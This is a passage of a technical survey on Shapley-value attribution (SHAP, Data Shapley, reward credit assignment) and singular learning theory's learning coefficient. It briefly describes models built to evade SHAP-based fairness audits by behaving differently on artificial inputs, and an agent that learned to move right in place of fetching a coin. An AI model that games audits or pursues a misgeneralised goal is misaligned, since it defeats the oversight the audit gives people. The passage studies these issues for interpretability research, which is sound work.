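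The proof splits any game into simple ones, in each of which a particular group earns a fixed amount, called its dividend, if all its members are present, and nothing otherwise. Players outside the group must receive nothing because they are null players. By symmetry and efficiency, the members must split the dividend equally, and additivity then gives each player's total. In the game with two identical examples, the dividends are 1 for A, 1 for B and −1 for the pair, because the two together earn 1 less than the sum of their separate earnings. A therefore receives 1 − ½ = ½.

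Anyone who accepts the game and all four properties must therefore accept the Shapley value. But the theorem takes v as given, and in machine learning the analyst has to choose it. The theorem also doesn't show that the four properties are desirable. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) points out that dropping any one of symmetry, null player or additivity makes other rules possible. It cites a game theory textbook that calls additivity "not nearly so innocent as the other two".

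### SHAP and the meaning of an absent feature

The best-known use of the Shapley value in machine learning is SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. It explains a single prediction. The players are the input features, and they divide the difference between the model's output for this input and its average output. If f is the model and x the input, the value of a set of features S is

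v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S] − E[f(X)],

which is how much the expected output changes once the features in S are known. For a linear model with independent features, each feature's share is its weight times the difference between its value and its average.

A model with ten inputs cannot run on three, so the analyst must choose values for the other seven. A conditional method draws them from cases that share the three known values. An interventional method draws them without regard to the known values, which breaks any correlation between the known and filled-in features. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the conditional version. Their general-purpose algorithm, Kernel SHAP, assumes that features are independent, because estimating every conditional distribution is hard. When features are correlated, it therefore computes an interventional value instead of the conditional value that defines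 SHAP.

The choice can determine whether an unused feature receives credit. Suppose a lender's model outputs 1 for applicants with a high income and 0 for everyone else, and ignores where they live. Half of all applicants have a high income and half live in a rich neighbourhood. In a rich neighbourhood, 90% of applicants have a high income. For an applicant who has both, the expected outputs are:

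| Known features | Conditional | Interventional |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Income | 1 | 1 |
| Neighbourhood | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

Under the conditional version, neighbourhood adds 0.4 if it comes first and nothing if it comes second, so it receives 0.2 and income receives 0.3. Under the interventional version, income receives the full 0.5 and neighbourhood receives nothing.

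The conditional and interventional values are both correct, but they answer different questions. An auditor who worries that lending decisions vary by neighbourhood may want the conditional values, because they show that neighbourhood predicts the outcome. An engineer who wants to know which inputs the program uses needs the interventional values.

Another problem is that interventional values depend on how the model behaves on combinations of features that never occur. If one feature is the product of two others, replacing it alone creates an impossible input. Kumar and colleagues describe work by Slack and others, who built models that discriminate on realistic inputs but behave differently on the artificial ones that Kernel SHAP generates, so the resulting explanations made the models look fair.

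### Whether the game matches the question

Kumar and colleagues also object to Shapley values when the features are independent, in which case this choice makes no difference. For example, a model might multiply two independent inputs, each with an average of zero. If the inputs are 10 and 0.1, the output is 1. Knowing only one input leaves the expected output at 0, so each input gets a credit of ½, even though one is a hundred times larger.

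If a third feature is added that exactly copies the second, the first feature's credit under conditional values rises from ½ to ⅔, and the second feature and its copy receive ⅙ each. Together they receive less credit than the second feature had alone, although the model's predictions have not changed. Two auditors who disagree about whether to list a redundant feature would therefore report different results for the same model.

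People can also misread the values as advice. In another of Kumar and colleagues' examples, a person's score is 2 − (x − 1)², and x has mean 0 and variance 1 across the population, so the average score is 0. Someone with x = 1 has the highest possible score, 2, and the SHAP value of x is +2. That person might conclude that a larger x would help, but raising x to 2 would lower the score to 1.

A defender can reply that SHAP is meant only to explain why an output differs from the average, using numbers that add up to that difference. Kumar and colleagues accept that the values have a clear meaning in some narrow settings, such as additive models, but they worry that users often don't know which question the values answer. They cite a study in which many data scientists misunderstood SHAP's output but still relied on it to decide whether a model was ready for use.

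### Data Shapley

*What is your data worth?* (Ghorbani and Zou, 2019) applied the Shapley value to training data. In its method, Data Shapley, the players are training examples, and v(S) is the performance of a model trained only on the examples in S. An example's value therefore depends on the learning algorithm, the performance measure and the rest of the dataset. *A Distributional Framework for Data Valuation* (2020) reduced the dependence on the rest of the dataset by averaging over datasets drawn from the same source.

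Computing exact Shapley values requires training a model on every subset of the training data, and 1,000 examples have about 10³⁰¹ subsets. Ghorbani and Zou instead estimate the values by sampling random orders of the examples. For each order, they add examples one at a time, retrain after each addition and record the change in performance. When performance comes close to that of the full dataset, they stop and record a change of zero for the remaining examples. An example's estimated value is its average change in performance over the sampled orders.

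"Data Shapley: Equitable Valuation of Data for Machine Learning" tested the method on small models. Inspecting training examples from lowest Shapley value to highest revealed wrong labels early in all three datasets. Ranking each example by the effect of removing it alone worked reasonably well for logistic regression but was about as good as random inspection for the other two models. In a task of predicting cancer from patient records, removing the patients with the lowest values from the training data improved accuracy.

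Even sampling requires far too much retraining for a language model. *Data Shapley in One Training Run* (Wang, Mittal and colleagues, 2024) avoids retraining by treating each training step as a separate game. The players are the examples in the batch, and v(S) is how much the loss on a chosen validation text would fall if only the examples in S contributed to the update. By additivity, an example's value for the whole run is the sum of its values over the steps.

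Wang and colleagues approximate the change in loss to avoid trying every subset of the batch. To first order, each example's credit is the step size times the dot product of its gradient and the validation gradient. The approximate game is additive, meaning that an example adds the same amount to every coalition. Averaging over orders therefore makes no difference, and the Shapley value equals the effect of removing the example from that step. They note that the result is the same as TracIn-Ideal, an existing score derived without game theory.

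The second-order version adds a term that uses the Hessian to account for overlap between examples. Suppose a model has one parameter θ, currently 0, and the loss on both the training and validation examples is ½(θ − 1)². A batch contains two copies of the training example, and the step size is ½. Together the copies move θ to 1, and the loss falls from 0.5 to 0. The first copy added moves θ to 0.5 and lowers the loss by 0.375, and the second lowers it by the remaining 0.125. Each copy's Shapley value is the average of these, 0.25. The first-order formula gives each copy 0.5, while the second-order formula gives 0.25. Real training steps are much smaller, which reduces the error. On GPT-2, an early language model, the error was generally below 10% for the first-order version and below 4% for the second-order one.

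However, each step's game starts from the parameters that the full run had reached by then. If two copies of a text appear thousands of steps apart and the model learns the content from the first, that copy receives nearly all the credit. Duplicates are therefore guaranteed an equal split only when they appear in the same batch.

Wang and colleagues trained the smallest GPT-2 model on the Pile, a large collection of texts. The first-order version added almost no training time, and the second-order version roughly doubled training time. In a 10-billion-token subset, about 16% of the texts had negative second-order values. After removing these texts and retraining, they reached a given test loss in about 25% fewer steps, not counting the first run needed to compute the values. Filtering with influence functions also sped up training, though slightly less.

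The method requires the validation text before training starts. Its fast algorithm also works only for plain SGD, so Wang and colleagues used SGD as a stand-in for Adam, the more common optimiser.

### Arbitrary choices and poor selections

Defining v is also difficult for Data Shapley, and *Semivalue-based data valuation is arbitrary and gameable* (Diehl and Wilson, 2025) measures how much the choice matters. One problem is how to score very small subsets. An ordinary regression with 100 variables has no unique solution for fewer than 100 records, so the analyst must either change the method for small subsets or treat them as worthless. Either choice is defensible, and neither affects the final model. But the first few examples often improve a model most, so the choice can greatly change how much credit each example gets. On a dataset about financial credit, it changed the median person's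 payout by about five times the average payout, and some people's by up to fifteen times.

Credit also depends on the scale of the performance measure. Suppose a model's mean squared error is 100 with no data, 25 with example A, 100 with example B and 0 with both. If v is the reduction in this error, B receives 12.5% of the credit. If v is the reduction in its square root, B receives 25%. The two measures always agree about which model is better, so the learning task provides no basis for choosing between them. Diehl and Wilson show that someone who wants to favour particular contributors can search efficiently through such choices for the most favourable one.

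The effect on data cleaning was smaller. When an analyst drops the lowest-valued 10% of examples, the choice of v changes the outcome for 2% to 5% of them. An analyst can also compute values under several reasonable choices of v and report the range. Measuring the effect of removing one example avoids small subsets, and the resulting ranking stays the same under any increasing change to the scale of v. But this method gives no credit to duplicates, the problem Data Shapley was supposed to solve.

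High Shapley values can also be a poor guide to choosing data. Suppose two identical examples teach a model to recognise cats and another two teach it to recognise dogs. Each example has a Shapley value of ½, so the values give no reason to choose one of each over both cat examples. *Is Data Shapley Not Better than Random in Data Selection?* (Tian, Fan and colleagues, 2026) explains that this is why picking the highest-valued examples sometimes does no better than picking at random. A game with n players has 2ⁿ − 1 coalition values, and the Shapley value compresses them into n numbers, so very different games can produce the same Shapley values.

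To fix this, they compute separate Shapley values for each validation example, then choose a training set that covers as many validation examples as possible, with diminishing returns for covering the same one again. They report large improvements over ordinary Data Shapley. The supporting theory assumes that if adding a training example to one subset of the training data helps with a given validation example, adding it to another subset never hurts. Their data rarely violated this assumption.

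### The core and wider families of rules

Game theory offers other ways to divide a gain. Yan and Procaccia (2021), in *If You Like Shapley Then You'll Love the Core*, argue for the core, the set of divisions in which every coalition receives at least what it could earn alone. If the players are companies selling data, such a division gives no group of them a reason to leave and train its own model.

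The core and the Shapley value can disagree sharply. Suppose a model learns a skill only if its training data includes example A and either example B or C, a copy of B. The Shapley values are ⅔, ⅙ and ⅙, as in the example with the copied feature. In the core, A and B must together receive at least 1, and so must A and C. Since there is only 1 to divide, A receives everything. That division is plausible as a market price, because two sellers of the same data would undercut each other. But giving B and C no credit would mislead a researcher who wants to know where the model learned the skill.

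Sometimes no division satisfies every coalition. If two identical examples are each sufficient alone, both would have to receive the full value of 1. The least core then minimizes the largest shortfall, which here gives each example ½. Yan and Procaccia prove that sampling can approximate the least core using a number of coalitions that grows only logarithmically with the number of players. They also reject the usual argument for additivity in machine learning, which is that credit for a whole test set should equal the sum of the credits for each test example. They reply that an analyst who wants credit for the whole test set can define the game that way from the start.

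In *Beyond Shapley Values*, Il Idrissi, Fernandes Machado and Charpentier (2025) propose choosing from two wider families of rules. One lets some orders of arrival be more likely than others, for example by having causes arrive before their effects. The other lets players split each dividend unequally. Both families keep efficiency, which the researchers consider the most important property for explaining models.

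The Shapley value can credit a feature that a model doesn't use. Suppose a model adds two independent inputs, and a third, unused input is correlated with the first. When the Shapley value divides up the variance of the output, the unused input receives a share of ρ²/4, where ρ is the correlation. At a correlation of 0.9, that is about 20%. Another rule, proportional marginal effects, gives it nothing. Still, Il Idrissi and colleagues consider the choice of the value function v more important than the choice of rule, because no rule can correct a badly chosen v.

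### Uses in alignment

In 2025 and 2026, alignment researchers used Shapley values mainly to divide rewards during training, and the experiments were small. A reward model gives one score to a whole response, which gives the language model little information about which words earned it. *SCAR* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) divides the score among the response's tokens, phrases or sentences. It calculates the value of a subset of these by replacing the rest of the response with blank spaces and running the reward model on what remains. In a film review that began by calling some scenes disturbing and ended by praising a moving story, the word "moving" received +4.0, while some earlier words received negative credit.

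Cao and colleagues prove that this division does not change which behaviour is optimal. The reason is efficiency: the shares add up to the original score, so every response earns the same total as before. Any other division that adds up would do the same, including an equal split among all tokens. The case for Shapley values therefore rests on how well models learn from them. Average test rewards were:

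| Task and model | Whole score at the end | Equal split | SCAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive film reviews, GPT-2 small | 6.86 | 7.73 | 9.27 |
| Summaries, Pythia-1B | 1.60 | 1.68 | 4.35 |
| Helpful answers, OpenLLaMA-7B | 6.93 | 6.17 | 7.31 |

A language model acting as judge preferred SCAR's helpful answers to those from standard training in 56.3% of comparisons.

Like SHAP, SCAR has difficulty with absent features. Reward models learn from complete responses, so their scores for text with gaps may mean little. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that SCAR assumes these scores are meaningful, and that it may not suit rewards that check only a final answer, as in mathematics. *ShapE-GRPO* (2026) objects that a cooperative game ignores order, whereas reordering words changes a response's meaning. SCAR partly avoids this problem because each word keeps its original position, and only the order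 in which words join the coalition varies.

Other researchers divide credit among several language models working as a team. *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (2025) proposes basing training signals on Shapley values. *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) gives the Shapley formula but approximates it by the drop in reward when one agent is removed from a completed attempt. If two agents each find the same correct answer, removing either one would not lower the reward, so both could receive zero. The exact Shapley value would credit both, because it also counts what each agent adds when the other is absent.

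Shapley methods are less established for tracing large language models' behaviour to their training data. *Helpful or Harmful Data?* (2024) estimates Shapley values for fine-tuning examples without repeated fine-tuning, using accuracy on a classification task as v. For pretraining data, researchers mostly rely on influence functions and other gradient scores, which don't average over subsets. Researchers who study a network's internal components usually replace one component's activations at a time, which can also miss components that perform the same function.

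## Singular learning theory: what Watanabe proved

Singular learning theory describes how models learn as data accumulate when their loss has flat directions, which are an obstacle for influence functions. The mathematician Sumio Watanabe began developing the theory in the late 1990s. Its central quantity, the learning coefficient λ, measures how complex a solution effectively is. A network with two million parameters can have a λ below 14,000, whereas classical theory would give one million.

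### What each parameter costs

A Bayesian learner keeps a distribution over all possible parameter settings rather than choosing one. It starts with a prior distribution and reweights each setting by the probability that setting gave to the observed data. The result is the posterior, and the learner predicts by averaging over it.

Statisticians can use the same calculation to compare whole models. For each model, they average the probability of the entire dataset over the prior and take the negative logarithm. Watanabe calls the result the free energy. The model with the lower free energy predicted the data better.

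Classical theory approximates the free energy of regular models. Watanabe (2022), in *Recent Advances in Algebraic Geometry and Bayesian Statistics*, defines a case as regular if exactly one setting fits best and the Hessian of the expected loss is positive definite there, so that the loss curves upwards in every direction. As data accumulate, the posterior approaches a normal distribution around that setting. Levine explains the cost of a parameter in terms of volume. After n examples, the posterior has a radius of about 1/√n, so with d parameters it occupies a share of the prior of order n^(−d/2). The negative logarithm of that share is (d/2) log n, which gives

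free energy ≈ nL + (d/2) log n,

where L is the lowest average loss on the n examples. Gideon Schwarz published this approximation in 1978, and statisticians know it as the Bayesian information criterion (BIC). Each parameter costs ½ log n. With 1,000 examples that is about 3.5, so an extra parameter is worth having only if it lowers the total loss by more than 3.5.

Neural networks violate both conditions. In the two-parameter network y = a·b·x, trained on data where y = x, the perfect solutions form a hyperbola, so the posterior spreads out along the curve and never approaches a normal distribution. BIC's penalty still counts two parameters, although the data can determine only their product.

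Watanabe built the theory to compare models of this kind. A statistician who fits a mixture of bell curves has to decide how many to include, and a network's designer has to decide how many hidden units to use. In *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion*, Watanabe (2012) lists mixtures, hidden Markov models, Bayesian networks and neural networks as singular, and remarks that a model designed to extract hidden structure "naturally becomes singular". BIC penalizes such models too heavily, so it tends to pick ones that are too small.

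### Measuring the volume of good solutions

Let K(w) be the excess loss of a setting w, meaning its expected loss minus the lowest expected loss the model can reach. Let V(ε) be the share of the prior that lies on settings with K(w) ≤ ε. As ε shrinks towards zero,

V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (log 1/ε)^(m−1),

where c is a constant. The exponent λ is the learning coefficient, and the whole number m is its multiplicity. A smaller λ means that near-optimal settings are more plentiful. Four simple cases show how it behaves, with each parameter between −1 and 1:

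| Excess loss | Settings within ε of the best | Length or area | λ | m | Half the number of parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| w² | w between −ε^½ and ε^½ | 2ε^½ | ½ | 1 | ½ |
| w⁴ | w between −ε^¼ and ε^¼ | 2ε^¼ | ¼ | 1 | ½ |
| a² + b² | A disc of radius ε^½ | πε | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (ab)² | A band around both axes | 2ε^½(2 + log 1/ε) | ½ | 2 | 1 |

The first and third cases are regular, so λ is half the number of parameters in each. The second has a single best setting but is still singular, because its second derivative there is zero. The fourth is the network y = a·b·x when the correct output is always 0, so every point on either axis is a perfect solution. At ε = 0.0001, the disc covers 0.008% of the square and the band around the axes covers 5.6%.

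For the same network trained on y = x, λ is ½ at every point of the hyperbola, while the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian varies along the curve. Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* that measures of flatness based on the Hessian depend on the coordinates used to write the model, whereas λ does not.

In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) interpret λ as a number of bits. Halving ε divides the volume by about 2^λ, so it takes λ more bits to find a setting with half the excess loss.

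### The free-energy formula

Watanabe proved that, for regular and singular models alike,

free energy = nL + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + a remainder that stays bounded as n grows,

where L is now the average loss of an optimal setting on the n examples. In a regular model λ is d/2 and m is 1, so the formula reduces to BIC. The volume law accounts for the middle terms. After n examples, the learner can barely distinguish settings whose excess loss is below about 1/n, and the negative logarithm of V(1/n) is λ log n − (m − 1) log log n, up to a constant.

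λ also determines how well the learner predicts. On average, the loss on the next example equals the increase in free energy from including it. Since λ log(n + 1) − λ log n is close to λ/n, the expected loss on new data exceeds the best achievable loss by about λ/n. With 10,000 examples, this excess is about 0.005 for λ = 50 and 0.02 for λ = 200.

This result depends on averaging over the posterior. Watanabe shows that choosing the single best-fitting setting gives a lower loss on the training data but a higher loss on new data.

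### What resolution of singularities contributes

The classical proof replaces the loss near its minimum with a quadratic bowl and computes the volume from that. No quadratic bowl approximates (ab)² near the point where the two axes cross. The volume is still easy to compute there, because (ab)² is a product of powers of single coordinates. In 1964 Heisuke Hironaka proved that a change of coordinates can bring any analytic function into this form near its zeros, though some functions need several overlapping patches of new coordinates.

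Suppose that in one patch the excess loss is u₁^(2k₁) · u₂^(2k₂) · …, up to a factor that is never zero. Changing coordinates stretches volume by a factor of the form |u₁^h₁ · u₂^h₂ · …|. Taken alone, the coordinate uⱼ must satisfy |uⱼ| < ε^(1/(2kⱼ)) to keep the loss below ε, and the stretched volume of that range shrinks as ε to the power (hⱼ + 1)/(2kⱼ). The slowest-shrinking part dominates the total volume, so λ is the smallest of these ratios over all coordinates and patches, and m is the largest number of coordinates in one patch that share that minimum. For (ab)², both ratios are ½, which gives λ = ½ and m = 2.

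Watanabe carries this out for a small neural network with three parameters, whose excess loss is

K = (ab + c)² + a²b⁴.

In one patch, we replace c with a new coordinate s, defined by c = ab(bs − 1). The bracket becomes ab²s, the loss becomes a²b⁴(1 + s²), and the volume stretches by a factor of |ab²|. The ratio is (1 + 1)/2 = 1 for a and (2 + 1)/4 = ¾ for b. The other three patches have no smaller ratios, so λ, the smallest ratio, is ¾, which is half the value of 1.5 used in BIC.

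The new coordinates also let Watanabe control the randomness of the data. The average loss on a sample differs from the expected loss by some noise. To show that this noise cannot invalidate the volume calculation, Watanabe divides it at each setting by the square root of the excess loss. At a perfect solution this ratio is 0/0, and its limit can depend on the direction of approach. In the new coordinates, the square root of the excess loss is a simple product that is a factor of the noise, so the ratio has a definite value everywhere.

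### Sudden changes as data accumulate

The formula also applies to a small region around one solution, with that solution's own loss and its own λ, known as the local learning coefficient. The posterior share of each region is proportional to e^(−free energy). For two solutions A and B, Wang and Murfet derive the log-odds in favour of A. Apart from smaller terms, they are

n(L_B − L_A) + (λ_B − λ_A) log n.

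The difference in loss counts in proportion to n, while the difference in complexity counts only in proportion to log n. A simple, less accurate solution can therefore dominate at first and lose later. Suppose A has loss 0.10 and λ = 50, and B has loss 0.08 and λ = 200:

| Examples | Free energy of A | Free energy of B |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 445 | 1,462 |
| 10,000 | 1,461 | 2,642 |
| 85,000 | 9,068 | 9,070 |
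| 100,000 | 10,576 | 10,303 |

The posterior gives A more weight until about n = 85,000 and less after that. Near the crossing, the log-odds move by about 0.018 per example, so the odds go from 100 to 1 for A to 100 to 1 against it within about 500 examples. The exact crossing point would vary between datasets, because the losses are averages over random samples and the calculation leaves out the bounded terms.

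Cullen and colleagues call such a switch a first-order Bayesian phase transition. They also warn against confusing the number of examples with training time. If a network suddenly improves late in a run on a fixed dataset, n has not changed, so this formula does not predict when the improvement will come.

These transitions require a model that can change its internal features. Watanabe (2026), in *A Statistical Difference between Single-Layer Learning and Hierarchical Learning*, compares networks whose hidden layer keeps its random initial weights with networks that train every layer. As the amount of data grows, the posterior can jump from one singularity to another in the fully trained networks, but it never jumps to a different region in the networks with a fixed hidden layer.

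When two solutions have equal loss, the posterior shifts towards the one with the smaller λ as training data grows. This matters for alignment because the agent that learned to move right would have had the same training loss as one that had learned to fetch the coin. If moving right had the smaller λ, more training data of the same kind would only strengthen a Bayesian learner's preference for it. Levine notes that the theory does not guarantee that the favoured solution is the intended one.

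### Conditions of the theorem

The theorem describes exact Bayesian learning, whereas developers train networks with SGD. According to *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026), researchers have verified the theory for Bayesian learning in small models, but its connection to SGD is still a conjecture.

The examples must be independent draws from one distribution. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (Sergeant-Perthuis, Tsigaridas and Tsukahara, 2026) describes the extension to data that don't meet this condition as an open problem. Words in a document depend on each other, so a language model's training data comes closer to meeting the condition if each whole document counts as one example. That makes n much smaller than the number of tokens.

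The log-probabilities must be analytic functions of the parameters, meaning that they equal a power series near every point. Many modern networks satisfy this condition. *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (2026) shows that softmax, tanh, the activation functions GELU and SiLU, and layer normalisation with a positive constant in its denominator are all analytic. Its proof concerns how a transformer depends on its input, but the weights enter through the same operations, so the argument also applies to them. The older activation function ReLU, max(0, x), is not analytic because it has a corner at zero. Networks that use it need separate treatment, and *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (Kurumadani, 2026) credits Miki Aoyagi with finding a learning coefficient for them.

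The parameters must also lie in a bounded region, with a smooth prior that is positive near the best solutions. Researchers can choose such a prior, but they have less control over a condition called relatively finite variance. For every parameter setting, the squared log ratio between the probabilities that it and an optimal setting give to an example must be, on average, at most a fixed multiple of the setting's excess loss. Troiani and Murfet (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals*, observe that all optimal settings must then make the same predictions. If two of them made different predictions, their total losses on n examples would typically differ by order √n, much larger than λ log n.

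The condition holds if the model can represent the true distribution exactly or if the case is regular. A language model is singular and presumably cannot represent the true distribution of human text exactly, so the condition may not hold for it.

Finally, n must be large, and the theorem does not specify how large. *PAC-Bayes Bounds for Gibbs Posteriors via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) develops a version for finite samples.

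### Known values for small networks

Finding λ exactly means resolving the singularities of a particular model, which is hard even for small networks. Mathematicians have exact values or upper bounds for some families:

| Model and task | Parameters | Half the parameters | λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product of a 100 × 10 and a 10 × 100 matrix, learning a matrix of rank 10 | 2,000 | 1,000 | 950 |
| Quadratic network with 10 inputs, 4 hidden units and 5 outputs, typical solution | 60 | 30 | 28 |
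| Tanh network with 1 input, 100 hidden units and 1 output, learning to output 0 | 200 | 100 | 5 |
| The same network with the activation function swish | 200 | 100 | at most 5.2 |
| Tanh network with 100 inputs, 10,000 hidden units and 100 outputs, learning to output 0 | 2,000,000 | 1,000,000 | at most about 13,700 |

The first row follows from the formula ½r(2d − r) for a d × d matrix of rank r. Measurements in *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (2025) approximately reproduced this formula. The second row uses a formula from Cullen and colleagues for networks that square the input to each hidden unit. Multiplying a unit's input weights by 2 and dividing its output weights by 4 leaves the network's output unchanged, so each unit has one redundant direction, which lowers the learning coefficient by ½.

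In both of these rows every hidden unit is needed, and λ is close to half the number of parameters. In the other three rows the correct output is always zero and every hidden unit is redundant, so λ is far smaller. The learning coefficient therefore depends on what a network has to learn as well as on its size, whereas BIC accounts only for size.

Kurumadani gives a way to calculate such bounds. For a network with one input and one output that learns to output zero, the method adds up the exponents of x in the Taylor series of the activation function, starting with the smallest, until the sum equals the number of hidden units. The last exponent can be counted as a fraction if it doesn't fit whole. The bound on λ is half the number of exponents counted. Tanh has only odd exponents, and 1 + 3 + 5 + … + 19 = 100, so with 100 hidden units the count is exactly ten and λ is at most 5, which agrees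 with the exact value. Swish has the exponents 1, 2, 4, 6 and so on, so for the same number of hidden units the count is 10.45 and the bound is 5.225.

The bound in the last row comes from Watanabe's 2026 comparison, and it holds when there are far more hidden units than inputs or outputs, and far more examples than hidden units. If the hidden weights are fixed and only the million output weights are trained, the model is regular and its expected error is about 500,000/n. Training all two million weights reduces the expected error to at most about 13,700/n, which is at least 36 times smaller. This result is for a task where the function to be learned is zero everywhere, and Watanabe does not calculate how much of the advantage remains when the network needs its hidden units to fit the function.

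Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues published the first algorithm that computes λ exactly for two-parameter models whenever the excess loss behaves like a polynomial near the solution. They applied it to networks that reuse the same two weights in every layer and found that λ can fall as layers are added. They also propose using the exact values to check sampling methods, which are the only option for networks with millions of parameters.

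## Estimating the learning coefficient in trained networks

Mathematicians can calculate λ exactly only for small or special models. Watanabe's theorem also covers every possible setting of a model's parameters, whereas a developer has one trained network or a series of saved checkpoints. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023) addressed both problems in *The Local Learning Coefficient*. They applied the volume law only to settings in a small ball around the trained weights w*. The exponent there, λ(w*), is the local learning coefficient. Watanabe's λ is the smallest local value among all the best settings.

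### Sampling around the trained weights

To estimate the coefficient, Lau and colleagues disturb the trained weights at random and measure how much the loss rises. They choose disturbed settings with probability proportional to e^(−NK), where K is the excess loss over w* and N = n/log n for a dataset of n examples. The estimate is

λ̂ = N × (average loss of the sampled settings − loss at w*).

This follows from the volume law. If the volume below ε grows as ε^λ, then under these probabilities the excess loss K follows a gamma distribution with mean λ/N, and multiplying that mean by N gives λ. With N = 1,000, the average excess loss is 0.0005 for the loss w², which has λ = ½, and 0.00025 for w⁴, which has λ = ¼.

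The choice of N comes from Watanabe, who showed that the average loss under these probabilities gives the leading terms of the free energy. Sampling inside a ball is difficult, so Lau and colleagues add a penalty, (γ/2)‖w − w*‖², for moving away from the trained weights. They conjecture that the resulting estimate still approaches the true local coefficient under suitable conditions on γ.

They draw the samples with stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which adds random noise to ordinary training steps. Each step changes the weights by

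−(η/2)[N × gradient of the loss on a random batch + γ(w − w*)] + noise,

where η is the step size and also the variance of the noise. The gradient pulls the weights towards lower loss, the γ term pulls them back to w*, and the noise keeps them moving. Each sample costs about as much as one training step.

Lau and colleagues tested the estimator on 545 randomly generated deep linear networks, which multiply their input by several matrices in a row. The estimates closely matched Miki Aoyagi's exact formula for λ in these networks, for networks of up to 100 million parameters. However, Lau and colleagues' advice on choosing settings came mainly from experience with deep linear networks, so the agreement is not an independent test of that advice.

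The exact learning coefficient is unknown for most other networks, so in ResNet18, an image classifier, Lau and colleagues could only compare estimates with each other. Higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum all led to lower estimates and better accuracy on new images, even though the training loss reached zero in most runs.

The learning coefficient measures how precisely a particular model's parameters must be set to produce a function, so a low coefficient does not mean that the function is simple in the everyday sense. Lau and colleagues construct a one-parameter model that blends the identity function with a random lookup table, in which the identity has a coefficient of ½ and the table has a coefficient of 1/16. They suspect that the coefficient tracks simplicity more generally in real neural networks, but this remains an open question.

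### Choosing the settings

The user has to choose several numbers, and a poor choice can change the answer:

| Setting | Too small | Too large |
|---|---|---|
| Step size η | The sampler moves too slowly and the estimate is too low | The sampler becomes unstable, and the estimate is too high or not finite |
| Pull towards w*, γ | The sampler can escape to a better solution, sometimes giving a negative estimate | The pull hides the shape of the loss |
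| Number of steps | The loss has not levelled off and the estimate is too low | No harm except the extra computation |

The right settings vary between networks. Lau and colleagues used step sizes from 5 × 10⁻⁷ for their smallest networks down to 2 × 10⁻⁸ for their largest, and discarded the first 90% of each run. *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* used step sizes thousands of times larger, runs of 400 to 2,000 steps, and values of γ from 1 to 5.

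The pull γ also reduces how much each curved direction adds to the estimated coefficient. A direction with curvature h should add ½, but it adds ½ × Nh/(Nh + γ). If N = 1,000 and γ = 10, a direction with curvature 0.01 adds only ¼. Like damping in influence functions, the pull therefore determines which nearly flat directions the method treats as flat.

Researchers also change N. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* (Hoogland, Wang and colleagues, 2024) replaced the dataset size in the formula with the batch size, because a large N requires very small sampling steps. A batch of 100 gives N = 21.7, whereas a dataset of a million examples would give about 72,000. A smaller N lets the sampler move further from w*, where the loss may have a different shape. For example, the loss w⁴ + 0.01w² has a true coefficient of ½, because the w² term dominates very close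 to zero. Without the pull, the estimator gives 0.44 when N = 72,000 but 0.26 when N = 21.7, because at the smaller N most of the samples fall where w⁴ dominates.

### A benchmark for samplers

The usual proofs that SGLD samples correctly assume that the gradient grows at most linearly with distance. *From Global to Local* (Hitchcock and Hoogland, 2025) shows that linear networks with more than one layer violate this condition, because their loss is a polynomial of degree four or more. Related results show that samplers of this kind can diverge on such losses. Watanabe's theorem guarantees that the estimator is unbiased as n grows, but only if sampling is exact and restricted to a bounded region. The penalty used in practice, however, does not impose a boundary.

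Hitchcock and Hoogland therefore tested five samplers on deep linear networks with known local coefficients. Lau and colleagues had compared their estimates with the smallest coefficient among all perfect solutions, which is only a lower bound on the coefficient of a randomly chosen perfect solution. Hitchcock and Hoogland's benchmark uses solutions whose coefficient equals that minimum, in networks of about 100,000 to 100 million parameters. It also includes more typical solutions, whose exact coefficients are harder to compute, in networks of up to about 10,000 parameters.

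Every sampler was accurate on average at some step size, but many runs of plain SGLD diverged at the step sizes where its average error was close to zero. Two variants that adapt the step size to each parameter, RMSPropSGLD and AdamSGLD, were accurate over a wider range and ranked solutions more reliably. Hitchcock and Hoogland prefer RMSPropSGLD because it fails obviously when the step size is too large, whereas AdamSGLD gets worse gradually. Both adaptive methods overestimated the coefficient at typical solutions, where plain SGLD was accurate.

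In a four-layer language model, where the true learning coefficients are unknown, RMSPropSGLD gave more consistent estimates over training than SGLD did. Consistency alone doesn't show that the estimates are correct, and language models may have kinds of flat directions that deep linear networks lack.

### The stages of training

Developmental interpretability, a research programme that began in 2023, aims to understand a network by finding the stages of its training and the internal structure that forms in each. A small group of collaborators, many of them at the research organisation Timaeus, does much of the work. They use the local learning coefficient because it can reveal a change even when they don't know in advance what to look for.

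Hoogland and colleagues trained a language model with two layers of attention heads, no MLP blocks and about 3 million parameters. They estimated its coefficient at checkpoints throughout training and placed a boundary between stages wherever the curve briefly levelled off. They then looked for changes in the model's behaviour and structure:

| Stage | Training steps | Main change |
|---|---|---|
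| LM1 | 0–900 | The model learns which token tends to follow the current one |
| LM2 | 900–6,500 | It starts to use word positions and learns common sequences of three or four tokens |
| LM3 | 6,500–8,500 | Heads that attend to the previous token develop |
| LM4 | 8,500–17,000 | Induction heads form, and the model gets better at using earlier text |
| LM5 | 17,000–50,000 | No significant change found |

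An induction head helps a model continue a repeated phrase. If "Zorald Pfaff" appears in a text and "Zorald" later appears again, the head raises the probability of "Pfaff". It relies on a previous-token head in the layer below, which records that "Pfaff" came after "Zorald".

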